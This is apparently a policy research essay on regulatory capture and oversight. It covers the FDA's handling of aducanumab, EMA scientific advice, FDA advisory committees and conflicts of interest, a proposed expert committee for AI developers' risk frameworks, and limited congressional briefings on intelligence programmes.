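The FDA's assumption that removing amyloid would help patients looks better now than it did in 2021. A trial has confirmed that lecanemab, another amyloid-removing drug, benefits patients, and the FDA gave a third, donanemab, traditional approval in 2024. But their success does not show that aducanumab works, and it came too late to justify how the FDA handled the evidence.

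### Was the collaboration to blame?

After complaints from Public Citizen, a consumer group, the FDA's Office of Medical Policy reviewed the available records of the agency's contacts with Biogen and interviewed six officials. In a report dated 30 May 2021, a week before the FDA approved the drug, the office found "no evidence" that the contacts before Biogen applied were "anything but appropriate in this situation". Alzheimer's patients badly needed new treatments, and Dunn thought one of the trials might be "a home run".

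The internal review was partly critical. It found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", that the FDA lacked a clear record of it, and that a joint briefing paper was inappropriate when the agency's own experts disagreed so much.

The House committees challenged the defence of the working group by noting that the FDA and Biogen agreed to work together in June 2019, before they had done the analyses they needed to understand the results. Dunn did not conclude until late September that the FDA had the information it needed. The finding that the contacts were appropriate would also have carried more weight from an outside investigator. The Office of Medical Policy, which investigated, belongs to the same FDA centre that handled the drug, and the office's director had supported accelerated approval at a briefing in April.

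Still, the case doesn't prove that working together caused the approval. Dunn may have wanted to collaborate because the drug already looked promising. The heads of the FDA's biologics centre and cancer centre, who worked outside the neuroscience office, also supported accelerated approval. But the recommendation they considered came partly from the office that had worked with Biogen, so their support is not independent confirmation.

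The effect on scrutiny is clearer. The experts with the strongest objections were absent from most of the joint work, and the FDA's internal review found that the briefing paper didn't give their views equal weight. The panel still rejected the evidence, but experts reading the paper could not always tell whose analysis they were reading.

### How unusual was it?

HHS OIG looked for similar problems in 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval. It had concerns about three: aducanumab, eteplirsen (for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease) and hydroxyprogesterone caproate, or HPC (for preventing premature births). BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) described the findings as procedural anomalies, without malfeasance or systemic problems.

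Three of the 24 drugs had such problems, but that rate can't be applied to accelerated approvals in general. The investigators chose ten of the drugs because people they interviewed had concerns about them, and all three problem cases were among those ten. The other 14 were a random sample and raised no similar concerns. This suggests that cases like aducanumab are uncommon, but 14 is a small sample. If a fifth of all accelerated approvals had such problems, a random sample of 14 would include none of them about 4% of the time.

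The investigators relied mainly on the FDA's own files, so a working group that left few records might have looked normal. They found 152 meetings for the 24 drugs, but the files had neither minutes nor a summary for about a quarter of those meetings. They also did not assess whether the FDA had made the right decisions.

The number of recorded meetings is a poor warning sign. The files showed 18 meetings for eteplirsen and 15 for brigatinib, a cancer drug that raised no concerns.

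Eteplirsen is a better example of how earlier involvement can affect a decision. Its maker had planned to show that patients could move better. The FDA decided that this was not feasible, suggested measuring dystrophin, a muscle protein, instead, and then helped reanalyse the data. Its review team concluded that the effect on dystrophin was too small, but the head of its drug centre wanted to approve the drug. Officials complained that the head had become too involved early on and had made clear an intention to approve the drug whatever the team found. The FDA's commissioner found the involvement appropriate and upheld the approval in 2016. Later, a reviewer of a similar drug doubted that its effect met the legal standard but felt bound by the FDA's earlier approvals, despite having had no part in them.

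HPC is a counterexample, because the FDA was still willing to refuse the company after years of discussion. The agency told the company that it would not approve the drug without more trials, and it kept to this when the company filed a formal dispute. It approved the drug in 2011, after three rounds of review, on condition that another trial confirmed the benefit. That trial failed in 2019, but patients could still get the unproven drug for more than three years, until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023 over the company's objections.

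### Advisers and assessors in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU, gives advice and assesses applications through two groups of experts that share some members. It receives 500 to 600 requests for scientific advice a year, according to the European Ombudsman's 2017 *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*. A working party names two of its members as coordinators for each request. They and their teams study the company's questions and write a report, which the working party uses to draft the advice. A larger committee then adopts it.

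When the company applies to sell the medicine, that same committee appoints two lead assessors, known as rapporteurs. Each assesses the data with a team and writes a report. The committee discusses the reports and recommends approval or refusal to the European Commission, which makes the final decision. EMA assigns different members of its own staff to support the advice and the later evaluation. But nothing stopped an expert who had coordinated the advice from becoming a lead assessor for the same medicine.

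The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2017 into drug regulators advising companies whose medicines they later evaluate. She published her findings in July 2019 in *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*. In about 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the lead assessors had also coordinated the advice to the company. Both lead assessors had done so in one case each year. Only about two-thirds of medicines had received advice before the company applied, so the overlap among those medicines was probably nearer 15%.

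### Why EMA's success figures prove so little

EMA argued that its advice works. It told the Ombudsman that 15% of applicants that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all applicants. The 25% includes the applicants that followed the advice, so the gap between them and the rest is wider than 10 percentage points. If they made up half of all applicants, 35% of the other half must have failed.

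The explanation could be that advice leads to better trials, that the companies that follow it are better at developing drugs, or both. In the invented example below, experienced companies fail 10% of the time and inexperienced ones 40%, whether or not they follow advice.

| | Followed advice | Did not | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced companies** | 5 of 50 fail | 1 of 10 fails | 6 of 60 fail |
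| **Inexperienced companies** | 4 of 10 fail | 20 of 50 fail | 24 of 60 fail |
| **Total** | 9 of 60 fail (15%) | 21 of 60 fail (35%) | 30 of 120 fail (25%) |

The totals match EMA's figures even though the advice made no difference to anyone. Some evidence suggests that the type of company matters. Jan Regnstrom and colleagues (2010) studied 188 applications to EMA and found that larger companies were more likely to succeed. Getting advice made no clear difference by itself, but companies that followed it did much better than those that didn't. This may be because the advice was good, or because strong companies can afford the bigger trials that EMA asks for.

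Lenient assessors could produce the same figures. Suppose that 25 out of 100 medicines deserve to fail even though their developers followed the advice. If the assessors approve ten of those 25 because the trials look just as EMA wanted, 15% of the 100 medicines fail.

To detect leniency, researchers would have to compare medicines assessed by a former adviser with medicines assessed by newcomers, including only those whose developers followed the advice. They would also need to check which group later had more safety problems or disappointing follow-up trials, because a higher approval rate alone could mean that the former advisers understood the medicines better. The numbers would be small. If 15% of medicines usually fail to win approval, we would expect three failures among 20. Only one failure would be weak evidence of leniency, because chance alone would produce one or none about 18%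 of the time.

### Should the adviser stay out of the evaluation?

EMA defended the overlap mainly by arguing that some fields have very few qualified experts and that excluding any of them could harm patients. It also pointed out that committees make the decisions, so no single adviser can approve a medicine. Nearly all the national authorities and companies that responded to the Ombudsman's consultation thought the existing safeguards were enough. Some added that keeping the same expert makes the assessment more consistent. EMA (2017) had earlier argued that getting to know a product early makes the later assessment more efficient. EFPIA (2019), the drug industry's trade association, described advice before an application as an essential part of developing medicines under complex rules.

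Many academics and civil society groups disagreed. They argued that an expert who has given advice may feel bound by it, or may fear for their reputation if they change their mind. CPME (2019), which represents European doctors, wanted EMA to bar people involved in early advice from becoming lead assessors. Critics also wanted EMA to publish the advice. Companies replied that early publication would reveal commercial secrets to competitors and discourage requests for advice.

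The Ombudsman accepted that advising on a trial is different from judging its results, and that EMA's committee sometimes overrules its lead assessors. But she pointed out that the lead assessors write the drafts that everyone else discusses, so they can strongly influence the debate. She thought someone who had given advice would naturally be reluctant to contradict it later. She did not identify any medicine that EMA had misjudged for this reason, so she based her case on the risk of bias and how the arrangement looked to the public.

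She recommended that EMA separate advisers from assessors "to the greatest extent possible" and ensure that at least one of the two lead assessors had played no prominent role in the advice. If EMA had to appoint a former adviser, it should publish the reasons. She also wanted each medicine's public assessment report to include a log of the advice and the names of the experts who gave it.

EMA's argument about scarce experts is weaker than it sounds. In about 90% of evaluations, it had already found two lead assessors who had not coordinated the advice. Requiring at least one such assessor would have affected only two evaluations in two years. Full separation would be harder in the rare specialties that worried EMA, but the Ombudsman had allowed for exceptions.

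EMA accepted most of this. *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019) reports that by November 2019 EMA had agreed to publish a log of the advice after approving a medicine and, where possible, to avoid having prominent advisers draft the evaluation. It also planned to name the coordinators in the log, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. EMA took until September 2025 to revise the rules for animal medicines. *Procedural advice on appointment and responsibilities of the CVMP rapporteur and co-rapporteur* (2025) now requires EMA's committee to consider whether a candidate for lead assessor coordinated the earlier advice.

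### Industry fees and recent changes

Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies user fees, which now fund about two-thirds of its work on human medicines. Filing an application that includes clinical data costs more than $4 million. The EMA also gets most of its money from fees. Companies pay the application fee whether or not the drug is approved, so the fees don't directly reward leniency.

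The FDA negotiates its fee programme with the industry every five years, and the resulting agreement includes deadlines for meetings and reviews, so companies have a say in how quickly their regulator must answer them. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA officials disputed their data. If the finding is correct, fee agreements can weaken scrutiny by making reviewers rush, even if the reviewers feel no loyalty to the companies that pay.

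The FDA has since updated its procedures for recording contacts with companies. In May 2026 HHS OIG closed its recommendation on meeting records as implemented. It also closed a recommendation that the FDA had not carried out, which was to define when a council of senior FDA officials must advise on an accelerated approval, for instance when the agency's own reviewers disagree.

The FDA objected partly because it feared that officials who had advised on a drug as members of the council could not later hear a company's appeal against the withdrawal of the drug's accelerated approval. The commissioner can ask another official to decide such an appeal, but only one who took no part in the proposed withdrawal. The FDA preferred to have the leaders of the relevant centre give the advice. That would keep more officials available for appeals, but it would also leave a disputed approval with the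 centre already handling the drug, as happened with aducanumab.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, which also brings companies and regulators closer together. Companies submit parts of the application early and stay in close contact with the reviewers. The FDA aims to review these drugs within one or two months of the final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The shorter review may bring good drugs to patients sooner, but it gives a sceptic who joins late less time to catch up.

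The EU also plans to provide scientific advice "more generally and in greater depth", according to the Council of the European Union's final compromise text of the new medicines law, *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). The text also suggests that scarce experts with competing interests could comment before EMA finishes an assessment but stay out of the discussion and the decision. EMA could treat former advisers in the same way when it has nobody else with the right expertise.

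## Do outside advisory committees keep drug regulators independent?

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of outside experts, mostly doctors, researchers and statisticians, who give the agency public advice on difficult decisions. The committee that reviewed aducanumab could judge the evidence without having spent a year working on it with Biogen.

### How a committee works

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes their members in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). Standing members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members who know the topic. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 core voting seats, including one for a consumer representative, and may include a nonvoting member from industry. Many drug committees also hear from a patient representative.

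Daval and Kesselheim (2023) explain in *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* that FDA officials control most of the advisory committee process. Officials usually decide whether to hold a meeting, set the agenda and write the questions, and they do not have to follow the committee's vote. Members receive briefing papers two or three weeks ahead. At the meeting, the company and the FDA each present, and members of the public usually get an hour to speak. A meeting often lasts five hours or more, but members typically have no more than 90 minutes to ask questions, discuss the evidence and vote. They vote electronically and all at once, so nobody can wait to see how a respected colleague votes.

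A committee member who never advised the company has no earlier advice to defend, and does not work for the official who did advise it. The public vote also makes it embarrassing for the FDA to approve a drug its advisers rejected. Daval and Kesselheim cite research by Susan Moffitt, which found that among drugs approved from 1986 to 2009, those that had gone to a committee had fewer safety problems after approval, provided the committee's members had few or no conflicts of interest. But the FDA chose which drugs to send to committees, so those drugs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

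Advisory committee members mostly see what the company and the agency show them. For the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA gave them a briefing paper written jointly with the company. It also asked them, in a leading question, whether "in light of the understanding provided by" some exploratory analyses, it was reasonable to treat the one successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members still voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA then approved the drug on the grounds that it removed amyloid, but the committee had never voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients.

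FDA staff also help choose the experts. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* looked at 88 meetings where half of the voters were temporary. If the FDA picked temporary members to get the answer it wanted, their votes should match its decisions more often than the permanent members' votes do. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's decision in 77 meetings and the majority of permanent members in 71, a difference that could be due to chance.

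### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers all 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015, including those on medical devices. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time. In three-quarters of these cases it was stricter than its advisers, for example by refusing a product they had supported.

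Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient. The findings differ mainly because of how long the researchers waited, as Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs show.

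| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee voted yes, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee voted no, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

(The second column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced.) After one year, the FDA had been stricter than the committee in 22 of the 30 disagreements, much as Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found. The FDA later approved more drugs, including some that had received negative votes. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies may have produced better evidence in that time, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA ignored its advisers. But it usually didn't ask them about the new evidence. For one use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, the committee voted to wait for a trial's results. The FDA waited,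 then approved that use without calling the committee back.

The FDA approved 78% of the new drugs in the second column and committees supported 71%, so unrelated votes and decisions would have matched about 62% of the time, well below the actual 88%. Still, agreement is weak evidence of influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, guessed what it was going to do anyway, or been chosen and briefed to agree with it. The 20 approvals after a negative vote at least show that a committee cannot stop the FDA from approving a drug.

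### Members with ties to companies

A committee could replace one source of bias with another, because the leading experts on a disease often work with the companies that make drugs for it. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 drug meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. If members without ties voted for the company 60% of the time, members tied only to that company would do so about 69% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none.

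The gap was much larger for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds were almost five times as high, which would raise a 60% chance to 88%. These members had advised a company and then judged its product, so this is some of the most direct evidence on whether giving advice weakens later judgement. But it doesn't separate the effect of giving advice from the effect of being paid for it, and companies may invite people who already like their drugs. Someone who advises several companies may be a sought-after expert with no special loyalty to any of them.

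Other research suggests that financial conflicts have less effect on committee votes. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014), a summary of Pham-Kanter's study, mentions two earlier studies that found no significant link between ties and votes. Daval and Kesselheim cite a study by James Cooper and Joseph Golec in which members with conflicts voted for approval 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for members without them. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research arguing that conflicts have little practical effect on vote outcomes.

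These findings can be reconciled. Cooper and Golec's comparison did not separate ties to one company from ties to several, which may have hidden the bias that Pham-Kanter found. That bias would also rarely change the result of a vote. In the median meeting, about 13% of members reported a conflict, or two people out of 15. Even if both were tied only to the sponsor and each was nine percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they would add about a fifth of a vote on average. They could have more influence by persuading other members during the discussion, which these figures don't measure.

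The FDA now allows fewer committee members with declared financial conflicts to take part. According to GAO, the agency granted conflict-of-interest waivers to less than 4% of participants in every year from 2015 to 2024. But it relies on members to disclose their own interests and doesn't check other sources. In 2019 it also withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and it had not issued a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance.

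The people who are supposed to speak for the public may have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 committee meetings that included votes from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected the representatives' votes. The ties are still a problem for tripartism, because a public-interest group can't be much of a check on a company that helps fund it.

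### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but 6% of those approved in 2021. The pandemic can't explain most of this decline, since it began years earlier and online meetings are easier to arrange. When the FDA gave the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, it explained in one sentence that it had skipped the committee because the drug raised no new or unexpected issues for its class. After criticism, it held a committee meeting before deciding on traditional approval.

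In April 2025 the FDA said it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, called their membership "a cozy relationship" and said company employees could still attend meetings and speak. The change probably affected few votes, because industry representatives already could not vote, and federal law still requires them on some committees. Layoffs that spring may have mattered more. Pink Sheet's *Recent And Upcoming FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* reported that most, if not all, of the staff who organised individual meetings in the drug and biologics centres had lost their jobs.

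George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre for part of 2025, wanted to stop holding advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. He called them "redundant" and a lot of work for the company and the FDA, and preferred to spend the time on broader questions. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills welcomed the FDA's decision to publish its letters rejecting drugs, but argued that these letters did not make the meetings redundant. The letters also contain the agency's own views, which are a poor substitute for hearing from people outside it.

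The FDA held five "expert panels" in 2025. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that Daval and Kesselheim criticized them. The speakers gave short individual talks, did not vote or discuss questions from the agency, and had not gone through conflict-of-interest checks. Many seemed "handpicked" for views that officials already held. After a July 2025 panel on hormone therapy for menopause, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the drugs' most prominent warnings, and Makary said the decision was based on the panel. Daval and Kesselheim accused the agency of "soliciting advice after it has decided what to do".

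The law on advisory committees requires open meetings and published documents, but a 1993 court ruling limited it to people who advise as a group. The FDA states on its website that individuals on its panels may offer recommendations, and Daval and Kesselheim think the agency chose this wording so that the law would not apply. Genevieve Kanter told Craven that the panels were probably unlawful but that few people would gain enough from a lawsuit to bring one.

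Makary resigned in May 2026. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees and sought their advice on some of Makary's controversial decisions, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). One of the first tests concerned peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with supporters of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Seven members of the panel had ties to peptide businesses, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. Seven votes could easily decide a close result, though the ties don't show that they did. A committee with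 a public vote and a formal agenda can therefore still give poor advice if the agency chooses its members badly.

In September the FDA began searching nationwide for new scientific members and consumer representatives. Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, and HHS named Sara Brenner as the replacement (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Because the law leaves most decisions about holding meetings to the commissioner, Brenner could reverse the policy again.

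### What a committee on AI would need

A similar committee could review AI developers' risk frameworks, and the EU already has a scientific panel on AI. Drug committees can do almost everything in public (only two of the 409 meetings that Daval and colleagues studied were closed), but publishing exactly how a model helped testers with a weapon would be dangerous. Members of an AI committee would therefore need security clearance and unredacted test results. They could discuss the results in private, then publish their votes, their reasons and a description of what they had left out. They should also be able to have an independent tester repeat some of the developer's tests.

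Finding members without ties would be difficult in such a small field. Disclosure forms should cover shares, job offers, research grants, free computing power and any advice the person has given on the framework under review. Pham-Kanter's results might suggest choosing experts who work with several developers, but the comparison with drugs may not hold. A drug company's competitor can gain if the committee rejects the drug. If a committee accepts a lax framework, however, every other developer can cite it to seek the same treatment, so a member with ties to several developers may have even more reason to be lenient.

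It would probably be safer to give most votes to people from neighbouring fields, such as statisticians, biosecurity experts and nuclear safety engineers. AI specialists with ties could present evidence and answer questions without voting. But the voters would then depend on those specialists to explain the technology, which is one route to information capture.

Strong opinions are harder to deal with than financial conflicts. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of a 1992 Institute of Medicine study of the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem. Many AI experts have argued publicly for years about whether the most capable models are likely to cause a catastrophe. Excluding all of them would deprive a committee of much of its expertise, so it would be better to appoint people who disagree with each other.

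The committee should also control which questions it considers. In the invented case, an overseer privately suggested a threshold of 20% and the developer chose 30%. The overseer's staff might ask the committee whether 30% is reasonable in light of the test results. Members could answer yes or no, but they couldn't suggest that a limit on repeated attempts would do more good. With their own staff and the right to add questions, they could raise this.

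Daval and Kesselheim recommend that at least one question to the committee be "confirmable", meaning that the agency must visibly follow or reject the answer. One such question would be, "Should the developer release models under this framework?" They also describe useful practices elsewhere in the US government. Medicare's committee rates its confidence in the evidence from 1 to 5 and gives companies no special presentation. The committee that advises on vaccines votes on the exact wording of a recommendation, and an AI committee could also vote on the wording of a threshold.

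Advisory committees would not help if the regulator could stop consulting them. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consult its clean air committee when it reviews air quality standards, and to explain any departure from the committee's advice. A voluntary promise is weaker, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed in 2021. It had a published procedure for explaining disagreements with its vaccine advisers, but does not seem to have followed it when its director overruled them on COVID-19 boosters.

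A law could require a review before a framework takes effect, and again whenever the developer or the overseer changes the grounds for calling a risk acceptable. The second requirement would cover a switch like the one the FDA made on aducanumab after its committee had voted. Developers revise their frameworks too often for the committee to review every edit, but it could limit full meetings to changes in thresholds, tests or safeguards, provided that its own staff, not the developer's, decided which edits needed one.

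## What happens when legislators are briefed on intelligence programmes in advance?

An expert committee on AI would have to judge some evidence in secret, as the intelligence committees of the US Congress have done since the 1970s. Members get most of their information about the intelligence agencies from the agencies themselves, which invites information capture. They often can't ask an outside expert whether what they hear is true or lawful. The president must also tell them about some operations in advance, so they may later have to investigate an operation they already knew about.

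### From not wanting to know to a right to know

For almost thirty years after the CIA was created in 1947, its overseers in Congress asked few questions. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, Johnson (2003) recounts how the CIA's director tried to describe operations abroad to Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer, in 1973. Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

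This changed in 1974, when the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. That year Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert action (attempts to influence events abroad without revealing the American role) unless the president told Congress why the action mattered to national security. A Senate committee under Frank Church then uncovered assassination plots, illegal mail opening and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, many in Congress blamed the abuses partly on the earlier overseers' "benign neglect". The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did so a year later.

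*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and normally to report it to both congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

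Congress created this option in 1980, after President Carter had kept an attempted rescue of American hostages in Iran secret from the committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that the Senate committee's chairman suggested that presidents who feared leaks could tell fewer people, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. According to the report that accompanied the law, consultation would also "share the President's burden on difficult decisions", but overseers who share a decision may also share the blame for it.

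Congress did not give itself a veto over intelligence activities. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) state that an activity can begin without the intelligence committees' approval. Members can object to the president or try to cut off funding, but the CIA can initially pay for an operation from a reserve fund.

A president can also give no advance notice, but must then tell the committees "in a timely fashion". Congress generally takes this to mean two days, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, but presidents have waited longer. President Reagan kept his approval of arms sales to Iran from Congress for about ten months in 1986, until a Middle Eastern publication exposed the sales.

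In 2010 Congress tightened the rules for limited briefings. The president must now give written reasons for leaving out the other committee members and send them a general description of what was withheld. After 180 days the president must either brief them all or explain again why not. The White House must also record which members it told and when. The two best-documented disputes about limited briefings date from before these changes, and better records would have helped in both.

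### A senator's letter to the vice president

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without court warrants. On 17 July 2003 officials discussed the programme with the four leaders of the two intelligence committees, even fewer legislators than the law on covert action allows for. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* compares such briefings with Gang of Eight briefings, which have a basis in statute.

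John D. Rockefeller IV, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He complained that he could not consult staff or a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (emptywheel, *Jane Harman v Jello Jay*, 2008). He also asked for more information and for "independent legal or technical expertise" (Brown, *Hume falsely claimed Rockefeller “has never said that he wasn't fully briefed”*, 2006). He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

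The letter does not seem to have changed anything. When the New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, Bush pointed out that the administration had briefed leaders in Congress more than a dozen times. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* reported that some Democrats denied ever approving it. Rockefeller then released the letter. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing and was "puzzled" by the letter, according to The Washington Times (2005). He recalled Rockefeller supporting the programme in front of Cheney, and thought a senator had plenty of ways to pressure a president.

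Roberts was right that Rockefeller had options, but most of them required telling someone else about the programme. To cut its funding, Rockefeller would have had to persuade colleagues who were not allowed to know it existed. The Senate's rules let the intelligence committee ask the full chamber to publish a secret against the president's wishes, but Rockefeller would first have had to tell the committee. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor, so he could have exposed the programme there. But that would have wrecked a programme that might have been lawful and useful, and Rockefeller's complaint was that he couldn't tell whether it was.

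Accounts of a second meeting conflict even more sharply. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the surveillance was legal, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, testified three years later that their consensus had been to continue. Several Democrats who attended denied this, and Nancy Pelosi said she had objected. Gonzales had written notes on the meeting afterwards, at Bush's request. Critics of limited briefings complain that members can't take notes, so the only written account of a disputed meeting may come from the side that wanted approval.

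The limited procedure may not even have been the right one. Secrecy News pointed out that Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither this programme nor the CIA's interrogation of detainees was a covert action. On that view, officials should not have restricted briefings on either to the Gang of Eight. The committee, however, later described the interrogation programme as a covert action.

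### What members heard about interrogation

In August 2002 the CIA began using what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on its first detainee, Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a restrained person's face to make them feel they are drowning. According to KEYT, the CIA first briefed Congress on 4 September, when it met Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee. By 2009 there had been 40 briefings.

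This notice was early by the standards of Congress, but it came after the programme had begun, so nobody in Congress had a chance to suggest changes beforehand. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the CIA also told the Senate committee's leaders in September of that year, after it had obtained legal approval for the techniques and used them.

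Legislators whom the CIA briefed on waterboarding disagree about what it told them. Pelosi said in 2009 that the briefers had described waterboarding as legal but had not said that the CIA was already using it. Goss remembered members understanding what the CIA was doing and supporting it. The CIA's list of briefings supported Goss's account, but the agency's director warned that the list might be inaccurate. It was wrong about Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002. Graham used his detailed daily notebooks to check the four dates on which the CIA claimed to have briefed him, and the agency conceded that three were mistaken.

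Members who asked questions got few answers. Graham asked the CIA several times for more information, but according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), officials knew he would leave the committee in January 2003, so they put off further briefings until then. In February 2003 Jane Harman, who had replaced Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the CIA's top lawyer. She asked whether the president had approved the techniques and urged the agency not to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah, which it did anyway in 2005. The lawyer replied that it would be inappropriate to comment on policy, and noted that government lawyers had reviewed the programme.

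The rest of the Senate committee was not briefed until 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had already entered CIA custody. Yet the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that in late 2005, while Congress was working on a law about the treatment of detainees, the Vice President's office had directed the CIA to brief selected Republican senators who were not on the committee. Those senators therefore knew more about the programme than most of the members responsible for overseeing the CIA.

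Without staff or documents, even members who attended every briefing could not have checked the CIA's main argument, that the techniques produced intelligence it could not have got otherwise. The committee's staff later examined 20 of the agency's most prominent examples and found all of them wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases the CIA already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the harsh treatment began.

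### How a briefing turns into consent

The CIA and its defenders later used the briefings as evidence of support. After several senators criticised the interrogation programme in writing, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program".

Justice Department lawyers also drew on the briefings in July 2007, when they had to decide whether the techniques would "shock the conscience", a test of whether government conduct violates the Constitution. Relying on the CIA's account, they wrote that no member of Congress in the private briefings had called for an end to the programme or described the techniques as inappropriate. The Senate study contradicts this. According to CIA records, Senator John McCain had told the agency in September 2006 that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were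 torture.

When the study came out in 2014, Hayden, Goss and another former director, George Tenet, replied in the Wall Street Journal that members' reactions to the briefings had ranged from approval to no objection. "No objection" covers members who were enthusiastic, members who were confused, and members who planned to ask a lawyer and then learned that they couldn't. The description may still be accurate for many meetings. Some legislators surely did approve in the year after the attacks of 2001, and the study's foreword describes how political leaders and the public urged the CIA to do whatever it could.

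A limited briefing gives a legislator knowledge, and hence some responsibility, but little power to act. It is more useful to the agency, because nobody will ask about the briefing if the programme succeeds, and the agency can say that Congress knew if there is a scandal. A legislator's objection will not weaken this defence unless the agency records it or the legislator is free to publish it.

The same could happen in the invented case of the 30% threshold. Suppose the developer had presented the figure at a confidential one-hour meeting and the overseer had only listened. After the accident, the developer could truthfully say that it had discussed the threshold with the overseer beforehand. The overseer's judgement might be sound, because it had no draft of its own to defend, but it would still have to explain why it had known about the threshold and said nothing in public.

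### The committee that turned on the CIA

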